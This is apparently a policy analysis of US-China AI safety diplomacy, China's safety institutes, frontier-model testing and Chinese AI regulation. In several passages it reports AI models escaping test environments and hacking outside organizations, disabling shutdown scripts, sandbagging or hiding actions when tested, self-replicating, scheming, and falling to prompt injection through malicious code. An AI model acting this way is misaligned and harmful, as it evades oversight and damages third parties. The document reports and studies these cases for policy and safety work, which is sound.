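| Government dialogue on AI | In both governments' texts | Officials discussed AI in New York in September |
| Protocol of best practices | Bessent's remarks in May | No published protocol; in November Bessent still described sharing best practices as a future step |
| Another exchange in November | In both governments' texts | The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen; no confirmed separate session of officials |
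| Channel for AI incidents | In both governments' texts | No public confirmation that it is working |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Reported after the Shenzhen meeting | No published list of what they are |

It is unclear whether the two governments have kept the November promise. The Korea Times took "the next exchange" to mean the meeting between the presidents, in which case they kept it. If the phrase meant a working session between specialists, they may not have. Because the September texts don't specify who should attend, either government could claim success, and a failure to meet wouldn't show which one was responsible.

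### Are the talks a route to more chips?

Sceptics suspect that China joins the talks to get chips. Their best evidence is China's conduct in Geneva. Roytburg also reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in Washington. Both governments chose to put the AI dialogue under trade negotiators, which makes a bargain easier because He Lifeng and Bessent can discuss tariffs, chips and AI incidents on the same day.

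However, China has not bought every chip it could. The United States approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, but as of May 2026 Beijing had held up the purchases. Lee says Chinese AI companies want the computing power, while security officials fear that buying the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. She expected the number of chips delivered to show which side was winning.

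The delay over the H200 chips suggests that chip access is not Beijing's overriding goal. A government in a desperate sprint towards superintelligence would probably have taken them at once, but one planning for a longer race might refuse them to build up its own chip industry. The delay is therefore stronger evidence against a desperate sprint than against a race of any kind. It also suggests that Washington may have less to trade than it thinks. When Xi asks for looser export controls, he may want to end America's power to cut off China's chip supply, which no single shipment would do.

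Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who studies AI in China, says the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. Under such a deal, it would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He proposes talks limited to extreme risks, which he thinks both governments have reason to manage anyway.

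His Carnegie colleague Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that offering China something in return for cooperating on AI safety would not work. The risks of advanced AI keep changing, so managing them takes a sustained desire to solve the problem, which a government making a "half-hearted concession" would lack. If Chinese officials only want to bargain, he writes, the Americans should walk away.

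Such a trade has two further problems. China could stop its safety work after receiving the chips, and the United States could not take them back. A deal would also make Chinese safety measures less informative, because observers could no longer tell whether China had adopted them out of concern about safety or to get the chips.

The best argument for trading chips for Chinese commitments is that the United States could penalize China for breaking them, by releasing the chips in small batches and stopping after a breach. In Patell and Guest's model, a strong enough penalty can restrain a government whatever its intentions. But American officials would have to detect breaches inside Chinese laboratories, which China has not offered to let them do, and every batch would make Chinese AI more powerful. The trade would be easier to defend if verification were in place before any chips were released.

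### Are the talks a way to play for time?

The timetable since May fits equally well with American reluctance and with Drexel's earlier suggestion that China might use safety talks to buy time for its own AI. Trump wanted to leave AI as it was, and two days before he received Xi at the White House, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. The United States proposed the incident channel, and China agreed to it within a week. If Beijing had mainly wanted to stall, it could have asked for months of study first.

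China's quick agreement is still only weak evidence of good intentions, because the channel may benefit China more than it burdens it. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, from the German Marshall Fund, lists several incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organizations. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of safety evaluations. Most of these cases involved American companies. If that pattern continues and both sides report honestly, Beijing would receive more warnings than Washington, which China would welcome even if it were racing for the lead in AI.

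### Does China's persistence show real concern?

One reason to interpret the talks favourably is that China kept talking without getting what it had asked for. In a video call with Bessent and Greer on 6 November, He Lifeng's side "expressed serious concern" about recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), but both sides agreed to make further use of their consultation mechanism. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips again just before the Shenzhen meeting. At the meeting, Xi still called for the two countries to work together on AI risks.

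China stayed in the AI talks, which is some evidence that it cares about more than chips. It is weaker evidence than a walkout would have been for the opposite conclusion, because leaving would also have endangered the trade talks. The September summit endorsed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods each way and extended a trade truce, which the two governments agreed in Shenzhen to maintain. China would therefore have had good reasons to continue the AI talks even if it had no interest in AI safety.

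China's decision to stay in the talks should change an observer's mind only a little about what it wants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a China that wanted only relief from chip export controls would have stayed with a probability of 70%, and a China with a real interest in AI safety with a probability of 90%. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely would now think there was about a 44% chance that China wanted only chip relief, down from 50%.

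China's growing expertise is better evidence of concern, and Singer argues that it is what has changed since the Geneva talks. Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. Singer concludes that both countries now recognize that they need to take such risks seriously. The danger has also become less hypothetical because frontier models have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Singer expects Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026).

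Expertise could also make the talks more revealing. Sheehan argues that a long technical conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and built safeguards against it, though he does not think Americans should believe a Chinese official who simply says that China takes the risk "very seriously". In Jervis's terms, such knowledge is closer to an index than a signal, because it is hard to fake in front of specialists. Sheehan acknowledges that it shows understanding rather than intent. A state could understand a danger well and still accept it in order to win.

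So far the 2026 talks have produced little public evidence of this kind. The official report from New York names a vice-premier, a treasury secretary and a trade representative. Specialists may also have attended, but neither government has published a list of participants like the one from Geneva.

### Fear of containment

Many people in Beijing suspect that Washington would use AI safety to hold China back. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. She attributes the suspicion to Washington's past use of national security to justify blacklists and export controls.

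Other governments have voiced the same worry. At the UN Security Council in September, the foreign minister of Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, said that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

American officials have given this suspicion some support. Bessent discussed guardrails and the need to stay ahead of China in the same interview. Chinese officials could see an American request to compare safety tests as a way to find out how good Chinese models are, or to collect reasons for banning them abroad. Singer takes the risk of leaks seriously for the American side too. He suggests that the two governments compare how they organize "red teams", who try to make a model misbehave, but not share specialized biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

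China's fear of containment is also convenient, because it gives the country a respectable reason to refuse almost any inspection. American negotiators could test whether this fear was the real reason by offering terms that gave the United States no advantage, such as each country running an agreed test on its own models and exchanging only the method. If China turned down such an offer, the fear would be a much less convincing excuse.

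### What would make the incident channel real

In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Several steps would turn it into something outsiders could judge:

- *Named contacts.* Each government would designate an office that answers at any hour and can reach its own AI companies. China's choice would be informative, because the foreign ministry could pass on a message, but the internet regulator or the industry ministry could order a company to act.
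- *A written threshold.* The two governments would agree on which events require a warning, such as a model that breaks into outside computers, and how quickly it must follow.
- *Regular tests.* Officials would send practice alerts and publish how long the other side took to answer, without revealing anything secret.
- *Reports of real incidents.* Each side would tell the other about accidents involving its own models, including embarrassing ones.

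China could take the first three steps whether or not it was racing, and they would still be useful in an emergency. Reporting its own accidents would be harder, because the government would have to tell a rival about failures by companies it promotes abroad, and the rival might use the information to justify new restrictions. If China wanted the channel only to get news of American models, it would not report a case like Kimi-K3 unless journalists had already found it. A prompt Chinese warning about such a case would therefore be better evidence of concern about AI safety than any of the texts the two governments have published so far.

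## What do China's AI safety bodies do, and who stands behind them?

China's AI safety bodies study and test powerful models, but there is no public sign that any of them can stop a company from releasing one. CnAISDA, which represents China abroad, is a network of eight existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. The technical work happens inside institutions such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has government support and also builds its own models. If specialists ever take over the US-China talks on AI, many on the Chinese side will probably come from this small group of institutions.

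### How Chinese experts got their institute

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to describe what followed in China. A group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart, and several said so at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Rival groups then founded institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese national institute.

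In November 2024 the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, whose founding members were nine countries and the European Union. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting, but China was not a member of the network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists possible reasons for this. China's bureaucracy may have moved slowly, the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

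CnAISDA made its debut three months later, at a side event of the Paris summit. Its members are:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- three laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- two think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology), which helps to set technical standards, and CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development).

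CCID differs from the other members because it has done little work on AI and mostly serves industry, including chipmakers and military suppliers. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development interests alongside the safety specialists. They also think the network form suited the government, which did not have to choose a winner among competing institutions. Canada and France have set up their institutes similarly.

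### The people and their backers

Tsinghua is the network's center and supplies its address and telephone number. Three people connected with the university contributed most to CnAISDA's standing. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, became its main public advocate, although its website did not list her in mid-2025. In a newspaper column at the launch, she urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended releasing models openly, arguing that this makes misuse easier but also helps people find problems.

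Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Yao and foreign scientists that warned of an irreversible loss of control over AI. Both men also served on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* alongside Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but as individuals rather than as representatives of CnAISDA.

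Yao and Xue expressed these worries before CnAISDA existed, so they are unlikely to have adopted them for its launch. The government's reasons for supporting CnAISDA are less clear. Fu said that it had government support, but no official confirmed this publicly until July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Huo Fupeng, who directs a center at the National Development and Reform Commission, gave that confirmation. The commission also promotes rapid AI adoption, so its support does not imply that it wants to slow AI down.

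CnAISDA's founding text calls for early warnings about AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and the Chinese version is equally explicit. The Action Plan, China's main proposal to other governments, appeared five months later and mentions neither kind of risk. The experts had gained a platform, but the plan did not include their strongest language.

### How it compares with the British and American institutes

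The same three researchers wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, October 2025) that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It was also not set up to do much research or testing itself.

CnAISDA had visibly changed little by July 2026, when it held a closed-door discussion of safety testing and critical infrastructure in Shanghai. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain and the United States. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress in automating tests of frontier models, and other members presented their own work. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), the official account from the Institute for AI International Governance, calls CnAISDA a "platform for dialogue and cooperation". It says CnAISDA will continue to advance research on evaluations,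 but mentions no staff, budget or testing program of CnAISDA's own.

| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of eight institutions | Government body | Government body under the Commerce Department |
| Main work | Representing China in international discussions | Testing models, research, international cooperation | Testing models, research, international cooperation |
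| Staff | None of its own that is publicly known | More than 100 full-time, as of mid-2025 | Government staff |
| Money | No separate budget publicly known | £50 million a year when founded, or about $68 million | Public funding |
| Access to models | No testing role of its own | Tests models through companies in Britain | Tests models through companies in the United States |

The American institute has also had problems. Its founding director resigned soon after President Trump returned to office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name, although the institute kept many of its functions. Government support for such a body can therefore weaken quickly in either country.

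A comparison with CnAISDA alone also understates what China can do. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin et al., 2026), Paul Triolo argues that foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was were asking the wrong question. He sees a growing network of laboratories, standards bodies and governance institutes that divide the work among themselves, much as China organizes its policy on semiconductors and biotechnology. This network can supply expertise, but it is less clear who within it could tell a company to withhold a model.

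### Has the Party got the supervision system it asked for?

In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety. The call appeared alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of that year. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An official in Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. Many observers expected the plenum's call to lead to an institute that would test frontier models.

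CnAISDA does not meet that call. A supervisor would need to obtain information from companies, examine their models and order changes, and CnAISDA is not known to do any of these. AI Frontiers describes it as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Regulators could still build a supervision system through government rules, without CnAISDA.

One member, CAICT, has begun something closer to supervision. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register for safety assessments. The assessments are presumably voluntary, since companies have to sign up for them.

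Senior officials evidently consider the job unfinished. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that more than two years after the plenum, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still calling for the "swift establishment" of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Chen's list of risks began with political security, so the system he wants may differ a good deal from the one Yao and Xue have in mind.

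### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory does the most substantial public testing of frontier risks in China. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed in 2024 that AI's safety should improve in proportion to its abilities. He called this the "45-degree law", after the line on a graph where the two rise together. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) adds a "yellow line", the point at which a model needs stricter testing because it may be approaching a dangerous level of ability. The paper presents this as an extension of existing company policies such as Anthropic's.

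In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI turned these ideas into the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. A red line is an outcome that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line is a realistic scenario that could lead to it. Developers identify these scenarios by looking at where a model is used, where the threat comes from and which ability makes the harm possible. For example, a model that anyone can use might cross a yellow line if it could correct the lab mistakes of a terrorist group trying to make a pathogen. An attack with mass casualties would cross the red line.

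Each model then falls into one of three zones for each risk.

| Zone | What the model has crossed | What the framework advises |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Neither line | Routine release, with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | The yellow line | Stronger safeguards and controlled release |
| Red | The red line | Suspend development, release or both until the risk is low enough |

### What the tests found

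*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) reports the laboratory's first results with the framework. The laboratory tested 18 models (eight Chinese, nine American and one French). The models attempted hacking exercises, answered questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and tried to change the opinions of people and of other models. In another test, AI agents had to keep an overloaded computing service running, and the testers checked whether the agents would copy themselves onto more machines without being told to. The laboratory used Inspect, free software from the British institute, for some of the tests.

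| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking; uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication; deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

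No model crossed a red line. Newer models, however, tended to score worse on safety in hacking, persuasion and collusion.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), published in February 2026, covers 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American. It updates five of the seven risk areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical weapons. The opening summary reports findings without sorting models into zones, so it is hard to tell from the summary whether the overall danger had grown since July.

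One of the worrying new findings is that training a model on data of which only 1% to 5% was flawed could make it dishonest about unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues also devised a harsher test of self-replication, in which an automatic process kept shutting down the agent's service and the agent could escape only by setting up a new copy elsewhere. One of the remedies they tested made models up to 62% less susceptible to being talked out of an opinion.

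In another experiment, researchers gave agents malicious code from GitHub, a website where programmers share software. At first, the attacks succeeded 82% to 95% of the time against all ten models tested. The researchers then added a written safety reminder to the agents' instructions.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded before the reminder | After the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 95% | 3% |
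| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 86% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 84% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 93% | 60% |
| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | 94% | 65% |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 94% | 70% |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 88% | 87% |

With the reminder, the success rate was still 60% or more for all six Chinese models tested, while three of the four American models improved far more. A state-backed laboratory that wanted only to promote Chinese AI would have had good reason to omit this comparison.

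The evaluations have three important limits. First, the laboratory chose from models that were already available, many of which anyone could download. If one of those had been rated in the red zone, nobody could have recalled the copies. Second, testing for version 1.5 ended on 31 January 2026, so the results don't cover later models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Third, the laboratory develops its own models, so it is judging competitors. Triolo finds little public evidence that it can demand to see private companies' models before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. The instruction to suspend work in the red zone is therefore only advice.

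### The Beijing institute

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, opened in September 2024 under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Singer and colleagues compare it to a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Beijing-AISI is not a member of CnAISDA, but Zeng's institute at the Academy is, and CnAISDA's website has featured him among its leading figures. Zeng has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could lead to human extinction.

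In February 2026 he and his colleagues published a set of tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). According to Triolo, the tests cover robots, AI used in science, agents that act on their own, and catastrophic and existential risks. Triolo sees a division of labor in which Shanghai builds the testing infrastructure while researchers in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why.

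### Why testing is a better signal than a launch

China's launch event in Paris is close to cheap talk. It required little more than a room, a website and some distinguished speakers, so China could have held it whether or not it was racing to develop AI. The event also gave China an answer to the question of why it had no safety institute.

Testing takes skilled engineers and computing power that a laboratory could use to build better models. This is a greater sacrifice for Chinese laboratories than for American ones because they are short of advanced chips. Several people told Alvin Wang Graylin in Shanghai that laboratories with too little computing power are more likely to skimp on safety. Testing also produces technical knowledge that is hard to fake, and sometimes results that embarrass Chinese companies.

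But a state racing to develop AI would also benefit from this testing. Engineers can fix the faults that tests reveal, and an army can learn from a hacking exercise how useful a model might be for attacking networks. Testing a model also usually takes little computing power compared with training it. So the laboratory's work is modest evidence that people with influence and public money take extreme risks seriously, and weaker evidence that China would give up speed. Legal power to delay a release would be a much stronger signal, because a racing state would lose time whenever the laboratory used it.

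### A seat abroad or a foothold at home?

CnAISDA looks in many ways designed to get China into foreign meetings. Experts launched it in Paris, gave it a website in English and described it as representing China. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mainly to take part in global discussions. DigiChina likewise saw a wish to join discussions from which the network of AI safety institutes had excluded China.

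Its founders may still be using that opening to change policy at home. In July 2025, CnAISDA organized the safety session at Shanghai's main AI conference, the event's first flagship session on the subject, and companies renewed their voluntary safety pledges there. At the same conference, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that systems able to improve themselves could exceed human control. The concern was therefore shared by people who had the leadership's attention.

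These accounts are compatible if the government wanted a voice abroad and the experts wanted action at home, but they lead to different predictions. If the experts are gaining influence, CnAISDA or its members should acquire funding, duties inside China and access to unreleased models. CnAISDA itself had shown no sign of this by mid-2026, but testing by its members had advanced considerably, which gives some support to the more hopeful account.

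The experts still face considerable indifference. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as obeying the rules, and that regulators care most about content. Triolo, at the same conference, saw a major change in thinking and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Both may be right, since Graylin was describing companies and regulators and Triolo mainly the research community, but companies and regulators decide what gets released.

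### The American blacklisting of BAAI

In March 2025 the United States put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's founding members, on its Entity List, which bars organizations under American jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid conversation, but a conversation about how to test an AI model is hard to distinguish from a technology transfer. A researcher who explains a testing method, or shares the software for it, might worry about breaking the law. AI Frontiers expected the listing to discourage exchanges that were still legal.

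This makes a lack of contact between Chinese and American specialists poor evidence that China isn't interested. Governments elsewhere have more freedom to engage. Singapore has worked with BAAI on finding weaknesses in AI systems, and the British institute has approached Chinese organizations. Organizations can also use each other's published tools without meeting, as Shanghai AI Laboratory has done with Inspect.

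The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai in July 2026 was to remove Chinese organizations from such lists. His Chinese contacts presented this as an easy gesture of goodwill, while American sceptics would see it as giving away real capability for very little in return. The United States could reduce the problem without delisting anyone by stating clearly which discussions of safety testing are legal. American specialists could then question their Chinese counterparts about the tests and judge the quality of the work.

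## Do China's rules and companies follow what it promises abroad?

China's rules and companies only partly follow what it promises abroad. Chinese leaders have warned their own officials that AI could escape human control, and the internet regulator's guidance covers that danger in more detail each year. But the rules that carry penalties mostly concern content, data and labelling. No national law requires developers to check before release whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or would resist shutdown. Chinese companies have promised to look for severe dangers themselves, but they face no fine if they don't.

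### What leaders tell their own officials

Warnings to Party officials are less likely than summit speeches to be a performance for foreigners, and subordinates are supposed to act on them. But the Party publishes many of these warnings and knows that foreign analysts read them.

Xi has asked for both AI safeguards and faster progress. In April 2025 he warned the Politburo, the Party's two dozen most senior leaders, of "unprecedented" risks from AI. He called for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. State security minister Chen Yixin quotes another of Xi's instructions in his own September 2026 essay. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates it as an order to advance AI research, industry and applications, improve regulation, and "firmly retain the initiative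 in the development and governance of artificial intelligence".

Chen does the same. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI the "main arena of global technological competition", with innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline. Jinrongjie's *AI Development Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges* (2026) lists his six risks, starting with political security. The other five are automated cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign domination of key technologies, disruption of social governance, and AI in warfare. The list does not include AI escaping human control. The passage on cyberattacks names two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, so his concern there is mainly what others could do to China with AI.

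In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, in which Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", the essay says, AI might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post on the Chinese debate by jacquesthibs (2026). But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the Chinese term translated as "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) can also mean a looser "intelligence burst".

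Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the warning. They include research on trustworthy AI, shared tools for tracing software flaws, laws, early warning systems, and undefined red lines. Qing Yuan suggests that governments that distrust one another begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Nothing in the essay would slow a Chinese developer down. The essay is mostly about what the world should do, so it is a weaker guide to China's domestic plans than its place of publication suggests.

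In a July commentary on the journal's website, *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Escapes Control?*, Zhong Yan (2026) drew a similar conclusion from a real accident, the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Zhong accepts that loss of control is a real risk, but rejects giving up AI development and blames America's market-led approach for the accident. Chinese writers can therefore use the danger to argue against Washington as well as for caution at home.

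These texts make it hard to believe that Chinese officials mention loss of control only to impress foreigners. But they are poor evidence that the leadership would accept slower development, because Xi and Chen both wanted faster progress and neither *Qiushi* author called for slowing down.

### What a developer must do before release

China's main binding rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which takes in most general-purpose chatbots, the provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, described the assessment in a 2024 technical document. Among other things, the provider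 has to:

1. check at least 4,000 random items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable;
2. write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks;
3. put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90%;
4. show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

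A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The 31 risks include discrimination, theft of trade secrets and unreliable medical information, but none specifically covers help with making a pathogen. TC260 told providers in the same document to pay attention to AI that can deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but it set no test questions or pass mark for those dangers.

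Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in power-grid software. The Interim Measures exempt research and internal use, so they do not apply while only the company's own engineers use the model. When the company launches it as a public chatbot, assessors ask it about politics, bias and privacy, but may never ask it to attack anything. If the company also makes the model downloadable, users can remove the filters that helped it pass the assessment.

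The exemption for internal use matters most for the risk of losing control of AI, because developers run their newest and least understood models internally first. OpenAI's models were in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face.

The focus on answers is another weakness. Zhong argues that hundreds or thousands of small actions by an AI may add up to an unsafe result, even if every sentence it produces is safe. Zhong was writing about an American accident, but the argument applies equally to a Chinese assessment that consists mostly of questions and answers.

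Officials know that the testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's technical center told state television in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional tests of models' safety guardrails, as well as tests for contaminated training data and hidden flaws in open-source components (CCTV News, *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On*, 2026). A new state-led benchmark for large models may fill some of the gap, though Richard Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, says it focuses on problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

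### Where frontier risks appear

The gravest risks appear mainly in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 writes it under the internet regulator's guidance and has updated it every September since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how the framework's language changed. In the first version, the drafters would not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. In Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, they added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and included "preventing loss of control" among their principles.

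Framework 2.0 had broad support among Chinese specialists. The Carnegie Endowment found that its contributors included China's most influential government-linked technical organizations, leading laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260 also recognized that AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction, and that it called for common guidelines on catastrophic risks.

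The 2026 update, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is more concrete. Its drafters see a self-accelerating trend in AI, driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier. They question whether people will be able to predict and control where this leads. They cite reports of models that:

- altered or disabled a shutdown script so that they could finish a task;
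- performed worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, when they detected a test;
- broke out of a test and into real outside systems to get a better score.

The drafters also admit that users can weaken or remove the safety features of open models, and that developers cannot update every copy. This is a particular problem for China because Chinese companies release many of their best models openly.

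The drafters call innovation the "first priority" but make risk prevention the starting point and aim of governance. On catastrophic risks, they promise to "actively research" common guidelines. TC260 had called for such guidelines a year earlier, and had since described the danger more fully but not produced the guidelines.

In *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV News, an interviewer describes the framework as guidance rather than mandatory law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, says regulators can still use it as a standard when they supervise companies. Companies may also follow it to win customers' trust. Chinese companies therefore have more reason to pay attention to the framework than its legal status suggests, but regulators would need some other rule to punish a company.

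China has added other measures since 2025. The table separates those with penalties from those without.

| Measure | Main subject | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Content, data and filing of public services | Warnings, orders to correct or suspend the service, and penalties under other laws |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Marks on synthetic text, images and sound | Penalties under existing laws |
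| Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | Network security, with a new clause on AI | Fines for breaching its other duties; the AI clause adds none |
| Supreme People's Court opinion, 2026 | Liability for harm from AI | Possible compensation if the provider is at fault |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Ways to detect, block and recover from improper behavior | No separate penalty |
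| Governance Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | A wide range of risks, including loss of control | None |
| Company commitments, December 2024 | Testing, transparency and internal organization | None |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the new clause in the Cybersecurity Law as a sign of continued attention, but one that introduced no new legal requirements. It also covers guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents, which set out procedures and institutions but mention frontier risks only briefly.

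The court opinion may change companies' behavior more. A software provider is liable for harm only if it is at fault, but the official commentary links greater autonomy to a higher duty of care for developers and providers (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). A company that lets an agent act with little supervision should therefore take more precautions. The threat of having to pay compensation is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe, since no company could pay for one.

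A general AI law could close the gap between the guidance and the penalties. Sun Xiaobo of the foreign ministry told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into such a law, and the planning agency promised in November to accelerate AI legislation. Neither promise came with a text showing whether the law will cover frontier risks. The law may also take time. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the internet regulator did not hurry to issue more binding ones and instead kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

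The US federal government has not made such tests compulsory either. In June 2026 Trump rejected mandatory licensing and ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days of access to some frontier models before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva. California went further in 2025 with SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. China has no equivalent, but unlike the US federal government, it requires a check before a chatbot's launch, which it uses mainly for content.

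### What 17 companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The industry ministry's think tank CAICT announced the commitments, and an industry alliance under the ministry's guidance led the effort. Some of the language is identical to that of the pledges 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 (Singer 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*).

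| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to make models misbehave, to find severe threats | Included | Included |
| Openness about what models can and cannot do | Included | Included |
| Internal teams responsible for safety | Included | Included |
| Protection of data and critical infrastructure | More detailed | Less detailed |
| Safety of open-source projects | A specific promise | No comparable line |
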